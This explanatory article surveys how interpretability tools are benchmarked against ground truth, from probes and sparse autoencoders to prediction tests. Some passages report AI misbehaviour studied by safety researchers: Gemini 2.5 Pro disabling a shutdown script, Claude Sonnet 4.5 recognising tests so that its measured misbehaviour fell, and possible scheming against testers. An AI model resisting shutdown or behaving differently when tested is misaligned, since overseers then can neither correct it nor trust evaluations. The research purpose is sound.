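# Ground truth and benchmarks for testing interpretability tools in neural networks

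## What interpretability tools claim and why the claims are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. An interpretability tool takes a trained network and returns a statement about how the network works or what it represents. Some of these statements are bound to be wrong. A benchmark should catch the wrong ones by comparing each statement with a ground truth, which is the right answer found without using the tool, but for most networks nobody has that answer.

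### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a code for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The last layer produces a score for each possible output, such as each kind of object in an image classifier or each possible next token in a language model.

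A training program sets a network's weights by running the network on many examples, measuring its error as a single number called the loss, and repeatedly shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers then test the network on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, because a network can do well on its training data by memorising it.

Developers choose a network's training data, loss and architecture, but they don't choose the method it learns for solving the task, which is often one no one would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small network, built like a language model, that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) by using Fourier transforms, which break a signal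 into waves. Measuring accuracy on held-out photographs would not have revealed that the fish models relied on fingers, because those photographs have fingers in them too.

### The main kinds of tool

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to an output. A saliency map, for example, estimates how sensitive the score for "cat" is to each pixel, and a researcher might conclude from it that the pixels around the ears drove the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map shows which pixels influenced the output, but not what the network did with them.

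A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. It usually has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into the prediction ŷ. A typical claim is that layer 12 represents whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the probe can predict this from the layer's activations, but later layers may never use that information.

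The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which tokens the network would rank highest if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C, the natural continuation, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer. A researcher would then claim that the network is already moving towards predicting C halfway through. One reason for caution is that the middle layers may hold information in a format that does not suit the output step.

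A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, sometimes with millions of entries. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and gives it a label such as "borzoi detector". The label is a claim about what the feature detects, and training the SAE does not test that claim.

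Circuit discovery returns a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given task. In the standard example, a small two-layer model completes the same A B C A B pattern with C. One component writes information about each token into the next position, and a second component uses that information to find what followed the first B. Researchers support the claim by intervening on the network. When they switch these components off, the behaviour disappears.

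The newest tools describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that takes another model's activations and a plain-English question as input, then answers the question. A natural language autoencoder uses two models. The first turns an activation into an English description, the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. For example, the first model might describe the writer of an English essay as a native speaker of another language. Native language is one of the attributes on which *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests these autoencoders.

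Claims in plain English are the easiest to read and probably the easiest to trust too much. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the autoencoders' descriptions include false statements about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with further training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the deeper worry that the rebuilding objective alone does not require a description to be related in meaning to its activation. A description could identify an activation without explaining it, as a barcode identifies a product without describing its contents. False statements about the computation are also much harder to catch than false statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text.

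### Exact weights and no answer key

Even when every weight in a network is available, there is no right answer to check an explanation against. The weights are the ground truth in one sense, since together with the network's layout they determine every output, but nobody can understand the network by reading them. The description "this model classifies cats" is readable but leaves out nearly everything. A useful explanation lies somewhere between the two, so it must omit something, and nothing in the weights shows which details it must keep and which it may drop.

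In a post called *The Ground Truth Problem*, interpretability researcher Jessica Rumbelow imagines two tools applied to the same cat classifier. One indicates that the network identifies cats by ears and whiskers, and the other indicates that it uses eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to understand, but that doesn't show which is closer to what the network does. Sanity checks can rule out a plainly broken tool, but they don't help when two working tools give different explanations. Many researchers then choose the explanation that looks more sensible, which Rumbelow considers a terrible idea. Ears and whiskers seem sensible to people because that is how people recognise cats.

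Researchers can test the classifier itself against known answers. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a label for each picture, and accuracy is the share of labels a classifier gets right. Capability benchmarks have problems, such as test questions leaking into training data and scores bunching near the maximum, but they do have an answer key. A claim that the classifier uses whiskers to recognize cats can't be checked this way, because the labels describe the photographs and no one has made equivalent labels for the network.

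There may also be no single correct label. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and test each one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simple logical steps in more than one way, such as "either, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Several different circuits inside the network reproduced its behaviour without error, and the neurons in a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one matched the network perfectly under intervention, and the same algorithm fitted several different places in the network.

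Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as rivals only if they shared the same goal and the same kind of simplification, which rules out the objection that a thing can have several good explanations at different levels of detail. A better objection is that the example is small. XOR on two inputs has only four cases, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. A richer task would eliminate more candidates, though a larger network would also allow more of them.

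Explanations of slightly larger networks have also been disputed. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, which generalize addition. Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that incorporated them. These disagreements arose even though the work was careful and the researchers had full access to the weights of small models. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

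### A chip that engineers understand completely

When no one knows the correct explanation of a network, one option is to try the tools on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them, which no one can do with a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

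They also knew what a good answer looks like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The lesion experiment is the closest to research on neural networks, where researchers routinely switch components off. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing its input high, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. A further 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. Jonas and Kording call this last finding "grossly misleading", since the transistors implement simple functions,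 such as adding, and are not specific to Donkey Kong or any other game.

Other methods gave results that were misleading in less obvious ways. The switching rate of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to light, but none of the five examples in the paper directly helped set that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.

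Some of the findings were correct. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, detected the registers' influence on the accumulator (the register that holds running results). But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that compresses all the activity into six signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip computes.

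The study is only indirect evidence about interpretability tools, because engineers designed the chip and, unlike a neural network, it learns nothing. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely even to brains. They simulated only the start-up of three games, and they concede that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled the code on the chip. Prior knowledge would also have helped, since someone who expects adders can look for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do what. Jonas and Kording also judged the results against their own idea of a satisfying understanding, whereas a benchmark would have counted each method's true and false findings.

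The study is still hard to dismiss because its results looked so much like published findings about real brains. Only the chip's known design showed which results were meaningless. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on such known systems, and interpretability researchers can now do this with networks that contain a planted algorithm. They have reason to do so, since some tools produce plausible findings even from networks with random weights.

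### Truth, usefulness and plausibility

A test of an interpretability tool may measure whether the tool's statements about a network are faithful, useful or plausible. A statement is faithful if it matches what the network computes, useful if it helps a person or program do some task better, and plausible if it sounds right to whoever reads it.

An explanation can be true but hardly plausible, like the fishermen's fingers, or true but of little use, like the clock signal in the microprocessor. A label can also be useful without being true. If a feature responds to snow but is labelled "husky", the label will predict the feature well on photographs of huskies in snow, but fail on a husky in a kitchen. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations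 over accurate ones. Sharkey and colleagues combine truth and usefulness by defining understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

An older and much-cited classification sorts tests by who takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that the field judged explanations largely by the rule "you'll know it when you see it", and distinguished three kinds of evaluation:

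- Application-grounded evaluation puts explanations in front of real users with a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores some formal stand-in for quality, such as how few terms an explanation contains, and makes most sense once human studies have validated the stand-in.

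The first kind of evaluation measures usefulness. What the second measures depends on the task. Choosing the better of two explanations measures plausibility, while predicting the output measures a modest form of usefulness. None of the three, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe them, requires anyone to compare the explanation with the mechanism. A researcher can score a prediction of what a network will do on a new input just by running the network, but must already know the mechanism to score a claim about it.

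## Choosing a benchmark task and the ground truth it needs

Most claims about a mechanism can't be scored directly, so a benchmark designer looks for an observable result that would differ depending on whether the claim is true. That choice largely determines what the score measures and how much work it takes to establish the right answer. It also determines which simpler methods could get the same score without an interpretability tool.

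### From a claim to a score

Choosing a benchmark task starts with stating exactly what the tool is meant to measure, because two tools of the same kind may measure different things. Suppose a model only adds its two inputs, 3 and 5. An attribution method that measures each input's contribution should return 3 and 5, while one that measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input rises by one, should return 1 and 1. Both would be right, but the sensitivity method would fail a benchmark whose ground truth is the contributions.

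The designer then derives something observable from the claim. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) more than 720 language models to make decisions according to known decision trees. If such a model screened loan applications, its tree might check income first and then, for low incomes only, age. A tool might report that income matters most. Knowing which fields matter should help someone predict the model's answer to a new application, and a benchmark can measure that improvement. In *Pando*, a second language model makes the predictions from the tool's output, so a correct tool will get a low score if the second model misreads that output.

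Next, the designer needs a way to get the right answer without relying on the tool. Zhong and colleagues can use the tree they planted and the model's actual answers. A second interpretability tool is a poor substitute. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers check a description by applying a different description method. Disagreement between the methods shows that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

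The designer must also name the strongest method that doesn't use the tool. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to know why the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A tool that examines activations would have had to improve on reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt.

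How hard this comparison is depends on the rival. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

That is an easy test if the people without the explanation have nothing else to go on. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, set a harder test in its 2025 call for proposals, *TAIS RFP*. It required projects that apply white-box methods to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available. The call also noted that combining the two may work better than either alone, which is a reason to score each method separately and both together.

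*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that standard machine learning will probably do better than interpretability tools wherever a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect from inputs and outputs. It recommends tasks where something blocks the standard approach. In one example, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learns to detect gender. The usual remedy would be to collect biographies of male nurses and female professors, but the task's rules forbid this. The task's designer has such biographies and uses them to score the result, so the answer is known even though the task is hard.

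Finally, the designer fixes the budget and the scoring method before anyone runs a tool. Zhong and colleagues criticise the earlier benchmark AuditBench for giving a black-box method a high budget while supplying SAE results for only 50 fixed prompts. In *Pando*, every method gets the same inputs. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out any help a good tool might have given in choosing better inputs.

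Deciding how to score a tool before testing it guards against wishful interpretation of the results. One member of the *Pando* team recalls tuning prompts several times until a tool seemed to work, then finding that the gain was not statistically significant or that they had looked only at the favourable part of the output. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend defining the scope and choosing baselines before running the method under several random seeds and settings, then measuring the results and reporting failures as well as successes. They concede that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis.

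### Where the right answer comes from

Some benchmark designers build in the answer that a tool should find. *FIND* (2023) contains more than 2,000 generated problems about functions with known structure. One function returns a country's capital, but is undefined for countries in South America. A tool that reports "maps countries to capitals" has found most of the rule, and comparing its report with the answer key shows that it missed the exception. A designer can also leave a network's weights random, so that it contains no built-in answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that tools including attribution, probes, SAEs and causal analyses produce plausible findings even on random networks. When designers use training to build in a rule, they know only what the network was supposed to learn. It may learn the rule imperfectly or develop other mechanisms alongside it.

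A designer can also hold out some data and record what the model does with it. This takes little effort and works on any model, but it only provides ground truth about the model's behaviour. Checking a claim about what a model will be able to do later requires training the model further and testing it, and each training run supplies only one case.

Researchers can sometimes establish ground truth by brute force. Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate explanation because their networks were tiny. For rare failures, brute force means sampling many responses. If a failure occurs once in a million responses, estimating its rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million responses, enough to see the failure about 100 times. Open Philanthropy suggested working in settings where such sampling is feasible, so that researchers can check more efficient estimates against the true rate.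 They then have to assume that a method accurate in those settings stays accurate for failures too rare to measure by sampling.

A researcher can also intervene by changing a component and recording the new output, but what that output implies about the network's normal operation depends on the kind of change. *InterpBench* (2024) notes that different ways of switching off parts of a network give different results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had a related problem with *MIB*, a benchmark for tools that look for mechanisms. Nobody knew how high or low a faithfulness score could go, so they added a model trained to contain a known circuit.

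Researchers cannot collect ground truth for some properties, such as what a model believes but may be hiding. They can press the model until it states a secret, but *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* warns of "false confessions", in which the model states a secret it does not believe.

The table applies these distinctions to the main candidate tasks. The rival is a strong method that makes no use of the tool.

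| Task | Ground truth needed | Cost | Rival baseline | Main way the score misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's answers on new inputs | The model's outputs on reserved inputs | Low | Guessing from other inputs and outputs | Knowledge of the subject can replace knowledge of the model |
| Predict generalisation loss | Average error on fresh data | Low to moderate | Error on a small held-out sample | Obvious differences between models, such as size, may predict the loss |
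| Estimate the rate of a rare failure | Frequency in a very large sample | High, and higher for rarer failures | Sampling concentrated on likely failures | Failures common enough to count may differ from those that matter |
| Predict later capabilities | Test scores after further training | Very high | Extrapolating earlier scores | With few training runs, a shared trend looks like foresight |
| Distil the model into a smaller one | The larger model's outputs on reserved inputs | Moderate | Ordinary distillation with equal computing power | The same outputs can come from a different algorithm |
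| Recover a planted algorithm | The designer's program | Moderate | Inferring the rule from inputs and outputs | The network may be tidier than ordinary ones |
| Find a planted behaviour | The designer's record of the training | Moderate | Questioning the model | The model may simply give the answer away |
| Predict the effect of an intervention | The output after the change | Low for each change | Changing random components of the same number and size | The change may push the network into states it never normally reaches |
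| Detect a property with no known answer | None | No price buys it | Asking the model | Agreement between methods can pass for truth |

The model's own outputs are the easiest answers in the table to obtain, but they provide the least information about mechanism because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms. Planted algorithms provide much more information, but only about networks built for the purpose.

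### Ways to test a hypothesis

Sharkey and colleagues list six ways to validate a hypothesis about what part of a network does:

- Predict activations and the effects of changes. A person or a language model reads the description of a component and predicts how strongly it will respond to new inputs, or what will happen elsewhere when researchers switch it off.
- Predict or explain unusual failures. Some researchers have used an explanation to construct an input by hand that fools the network.
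- Build a replacement by hand. Cammarata and colleagues swapped the parts of a curve detector in an image network for simple handmade ones.
- Test on a network with a known algorithm, as Conmy and colleagues did with a tool that traces behaviour to internal components.
- Use the hypothesis to reach an engineering goal, such as debugging a classifier.
- Reach that goal as well as the best rival methods do, on realistic tasks that nobody has picked to suit the tool.

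Researchers can compare an explanation with the mechanism itself only when they know the network's algorithm. Predictions and handmade replacements test the explanation's consequences, and engineering goals test its usefulness. Sharkey and colleagues warn that demonstrations of usefulness without competition may favour methods that work only on simple tasks or in the best case. A benchmark has to go further than any one of these tests because it judges a tool by many hypotheses, not just the one that worked out best.

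Open Philanthropy invited two kinds of benchmark project. Researchers could build collections of networks that implement known algorithms, preferably realistic ones, and score tools on identifying the algorithm. Or they could argue for an intermediate goal for interpretability and then turn it into a benchmark. Arguing for the goal first matters because a team that starts with a convenient metric can spend a long time improving it before anyone asks what purpose it serves.

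### The dispute over proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came to think it had done this. In December 2025 it announced that it would give up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and measure its progress by proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, such as making a future model safe. Nanda explains the change for the team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

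Much of the argument rests on the team's own work on SAEs. During 2024, the team tried to reduce their reconstruction error, the gap between the original activations and the SAE's version of them, while keeping the number of active features small. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from a practical test of its prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly did not, and the team then made SAE research a lower priority.

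*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Amer, 2026) discusses another of the team's examples. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misbehaviour rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The example supports using simple tools, but it also shows a proxy failing, since the tests had stopped measuring how the model would behave elsewhere. The 8% figure is not a ground truth either, because the subtraction may have removed only part of the recognition.

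Amer supports the new direction but considers this kind of drift its central open problem. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes openly that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to attack their own proxies regularly, but Amer replies that this doesn't let them tell when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. A second task that nobody uses for tuning would give some warning, because scores on the two tasks would diverge unless both had the same flaw.

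Others think understanding is worth pursuing for itself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also make it more likely to keep working on future models, or at least give some warning before it fails.

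Gao disputes that this research lacks feedback and proposes two kinds of test. One replaces a feature's real activations with activations simulated from its written explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. The other tests whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, using causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. Every existing tool scores exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. A benchmark also has to start with weaker tests, because a test that every tool fails completely cannot rank them.

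A reply to Gao's post argues that complete understanding is out of reach, because being certain of one answer about a network would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. It adds that if the aim is only a well-supported answer, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. The two sides are close on measurement. Gao also wants numbers, and the DeepMind team accepts a falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation as a proxy task. They disagree more about whether a better explanation counts as progress before it helps with anything else.

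*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that one research programme cannot easily pursue both understanding and usefulness. Black-box methods compete on the same metric without the extra effort of studying a network's internals, so the projects that survive will be those that beat the baselines, whether or not they explain anything. The post supports this prediction about incentives with a single example, natural language autoencoders. Publishing separate scores for understanding and usefulness would at least make any loss of understanding visible.

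Skipping the explanation may also save less work than it seems to. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that the work moves from using a tool to validating it. A probe for deception needs only a few training examples, but if nobody knows what it responds to, it needs far more testing before its users can rely on it.

Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that the field should judge its findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* offers a reason that even someone interested only in understanding could accept. If an insight lets researchers solve a problem that no one else can, even a toy problem, that is evidence that the insight is real. Because this argument depends on nobody else being able to solve the problem, the choice of rival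 methods to compare against matters even to people who don't care about applications.

### Present-day problems or constructed ones

Researchers who accept proxy tasks still disagree about where to find them. They can study problems in current models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizing when it is being tested, or they can build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property.

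The DeepMind team prefers current models because it considers toy networks, very small language models and model organisms so artificial that researchers may end up studying quirks that occur nowhere else. It doesn't rule them out but wants a more convincing case for each project that uses them.

The opposing argument is that current models are a poor guide to future ones, which will be harder to evaluate, more aware of their situation and possibly scheming against their testers. Prefilling illustrates the problem. A researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "The secret is", and lets the model continue. This may work on current models only because they are not wary of it. Researchers could instead teach a model about prefilling and then test the technique on it. The set-up would be contrived, but it might be better evidence of how well prefilling will work on future models.

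The disagreement is smaller when a model organism has a specific purpose. Defenders of the team's position accept model organisms that test one narrow phenomenon expected in future models, and mainly doubt that exploring them freely will lead to general discoveries. Most benchmarks test something narrow, and they need known answers, which current models seldom provide. Barez and colleagues even give a model organism as an example of pragmatic research. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that did not know the goal competed to find it. Success at this task is good evidence that a tool can find a planted goal, but weaker evidence that it can find goals that arise during ordinary training, which may leave different traces inside the network.

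## Predicting a model's answers on unseen inputs

In a prediction test, researchers give a tool's output to a reader, either a person or a language model, who predicts how the network will answer new inputs. The researchers then run the network on those inputs and count the matches. Simulatability is the term for how well an explanation lets a reader simulate the network in this way.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

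Readers can often guess a model's answers without any explanation, so they have to make each prediction twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader sees an input, the model's answer to it, and a second, slightly different input, then predicts the model's answer to the second. The reader predicts again after seeing an explanation of the model's first answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the change as a share of the improvement that was possible:

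gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.25, because a quarter of the reader's errors have gone. A negative gain means that the explanation made the predictions worse.

The new inputs must be close enough to the old ones for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues cite a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The reader must predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include. To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues used real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and paired each with others that differed in at most two features.

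### Why not simply run the network?

Anyone who has the network and the new input can predict the answer perfectly by running the network. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a version of this problem in *ALMANACS*, a prediction benchmark for language models. A tool could "explain" a model by copying its weights, which would allow perfect prediction but give almost no understanding.

Most of these benchmarks use prediction only as a test of explanations, because a complete and faithful explanation would make accurate prediction possible. When an explanation doesn't improve predictions, either it lacks something or the reader failed to use it. An explanation can also improve predictions and still be wrong about the mechanism.

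Prediction is useful in itself when there are too many inputs to run the model on all of them. One task in *Pando* describes cars by ten fields, which allow about 16 trillion different cars. A rule such as "buy if the car does 32 miles per gallon or less" covers all of them, so a reader can tell, without running the model, which cars it would reject.

Predicting a model's answers is also useful when the inputs that matter are not yet available. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on simple tasks that several different rules could solve perfectly, so networks following different rules could give identical answers on familiar inputs. The researchers successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns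 on familiar ones. These patterns show how strongly the network draws on each part of an input when processing another part. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that estimates of this kind are critical for safe deployment, especially where labelled data is scarce.

The predictions worked even where the obvious causal explanation was false. Li and colleagues switched off the attention patterns and found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. A good score on a prediction test is therefore weak evidence about cause and effect inside a network.

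### Early tests on neurons and functions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used prediction to test descriptions of single neurons. They gave GPT-4 some texts with a neuron's activation on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score depends on how well these simulated activations correlate with the real ones. This method is called simulation scoring.

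OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

A bad description can still get a high score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains "stop" ten times, five of them after one of those words. The description "responds to the word stop" would predict ten activations, five of them wrong, but the correlation would still be about 0.71. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

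Nobody has an official description of a GPT-2 neuron to compare with GPT-4's. The functions in *FIND* do have known descriptions, and the benchmark scores attempts to recover them in two ways. For a numeric function f, the tool under test writes code for its own version g, and it succeeds if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1,

that is, if the average squared error is less than a tenth of the function's average squared value. For a description in words, a language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs fits. One pair comes from the true function and the other two usually come from different functions, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

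Checking whether code reproduces a function's outputs exactly can give a very different score from checking whether a description identifies the right input-output pair. On functions that manipulate text, such as reversing a word, GPT-4 scored 23% on the first test and 82% on the second. A vague description is often enough to rule out two unrelated functions. Across the whole benchmark, the best GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed a small exception.

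GPT-4's choice of test inputs also affected its score. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids. When the researchers supplied some example inputs first, its score on functions of this type rose from 56% to 89%. *FIND* gave the tools no activations to examine, so these results measure how well a language model experiments and describes what it finds.

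### Readers who don't need the explanation

*ALMANACS* tested explanations of real language models. Mills and colleagues chose questions without an objectively correct answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. If the questions had been about calculus, a calculus textbook would have counted as a good explanation of any model that usually got them right, because it would have helped predict the model's answers.

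Mills and colleagues showed GPT-4 ten similar questions with a model's answers and explanations of them, then asked it to estimate the probability that the model would say yes to a new question. The new questions contained phrases that were missing from all the examples. The researchers tried four kinds of explanation, including attention weights, an attribution method and the model's own account of its reasoning. On average, none of them improved GPT-4's predictions compared with showing it the questions and answers alone. GPT-4 did predict better with explanations that the researchers knew to be correct, so its own limitations probably don't fully explain the result.

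Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more general problem with language models as readers. They tested explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography, on inputs chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A reader that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. But readers given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

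Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" introduced another shortcut. Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It outscored every real method because it revealed which label stood for which profession. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing on more of the model's errors, and choosing tasks that the reader can't solve from general knowledge. Their readers were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may use explanations better.

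Another solution is to do without a reader. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn each explanation into a prediction by a fixed formula,

g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ),

where cⱼ(xⱼ) is the effect that the explanation assigns to feature j at its current value and a sets the overall level. With nothing else to adjust, a clever reader can't rescue a bad explanation. On 13 datasets, explanations from SHAP, a popular attribution method, reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 54% for LIME, another popular method. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the effects among each feature's values, SHAP's score fell to −0.42, which is worse than always guessing the average.

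However, a sum can't express a rule in which one feature matters only for certain values of another. If mileage affects a model's answers only for used cars, the formula will misrepresent even a perfect explanation.

### Models that explain themselves

The strongest alternative to an interpretability tool may be the model's own explanation. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. On 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of readers' errors in predicting the models' answers. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

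Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, reports that explanations from two Qwen models gave readers no overall benefit when the models behaved unusually or made mistakes on open-ended prompts. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak readers but hurt strong ones, because the trained models gave specific, confident and often wrong accounts of what would change their behaviour.

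When a model's self-explanations are accurate, it is hard to tell how much an interpretability tool contributes. Suppose a tool that examines activations finds that a model rejects loan applicants because of their age. If asking the model would have revealed the same reason, the tool has added nothing. *Pando* uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting the tool in such a case.

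Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the queries and answers already observed, V the model's verbal explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Write Acc* for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, together with X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

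The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. Output that supplies no new information cannot improve accuracy, and output that supplies 0.02 nats can improve it by at most √(½ × 0.02) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

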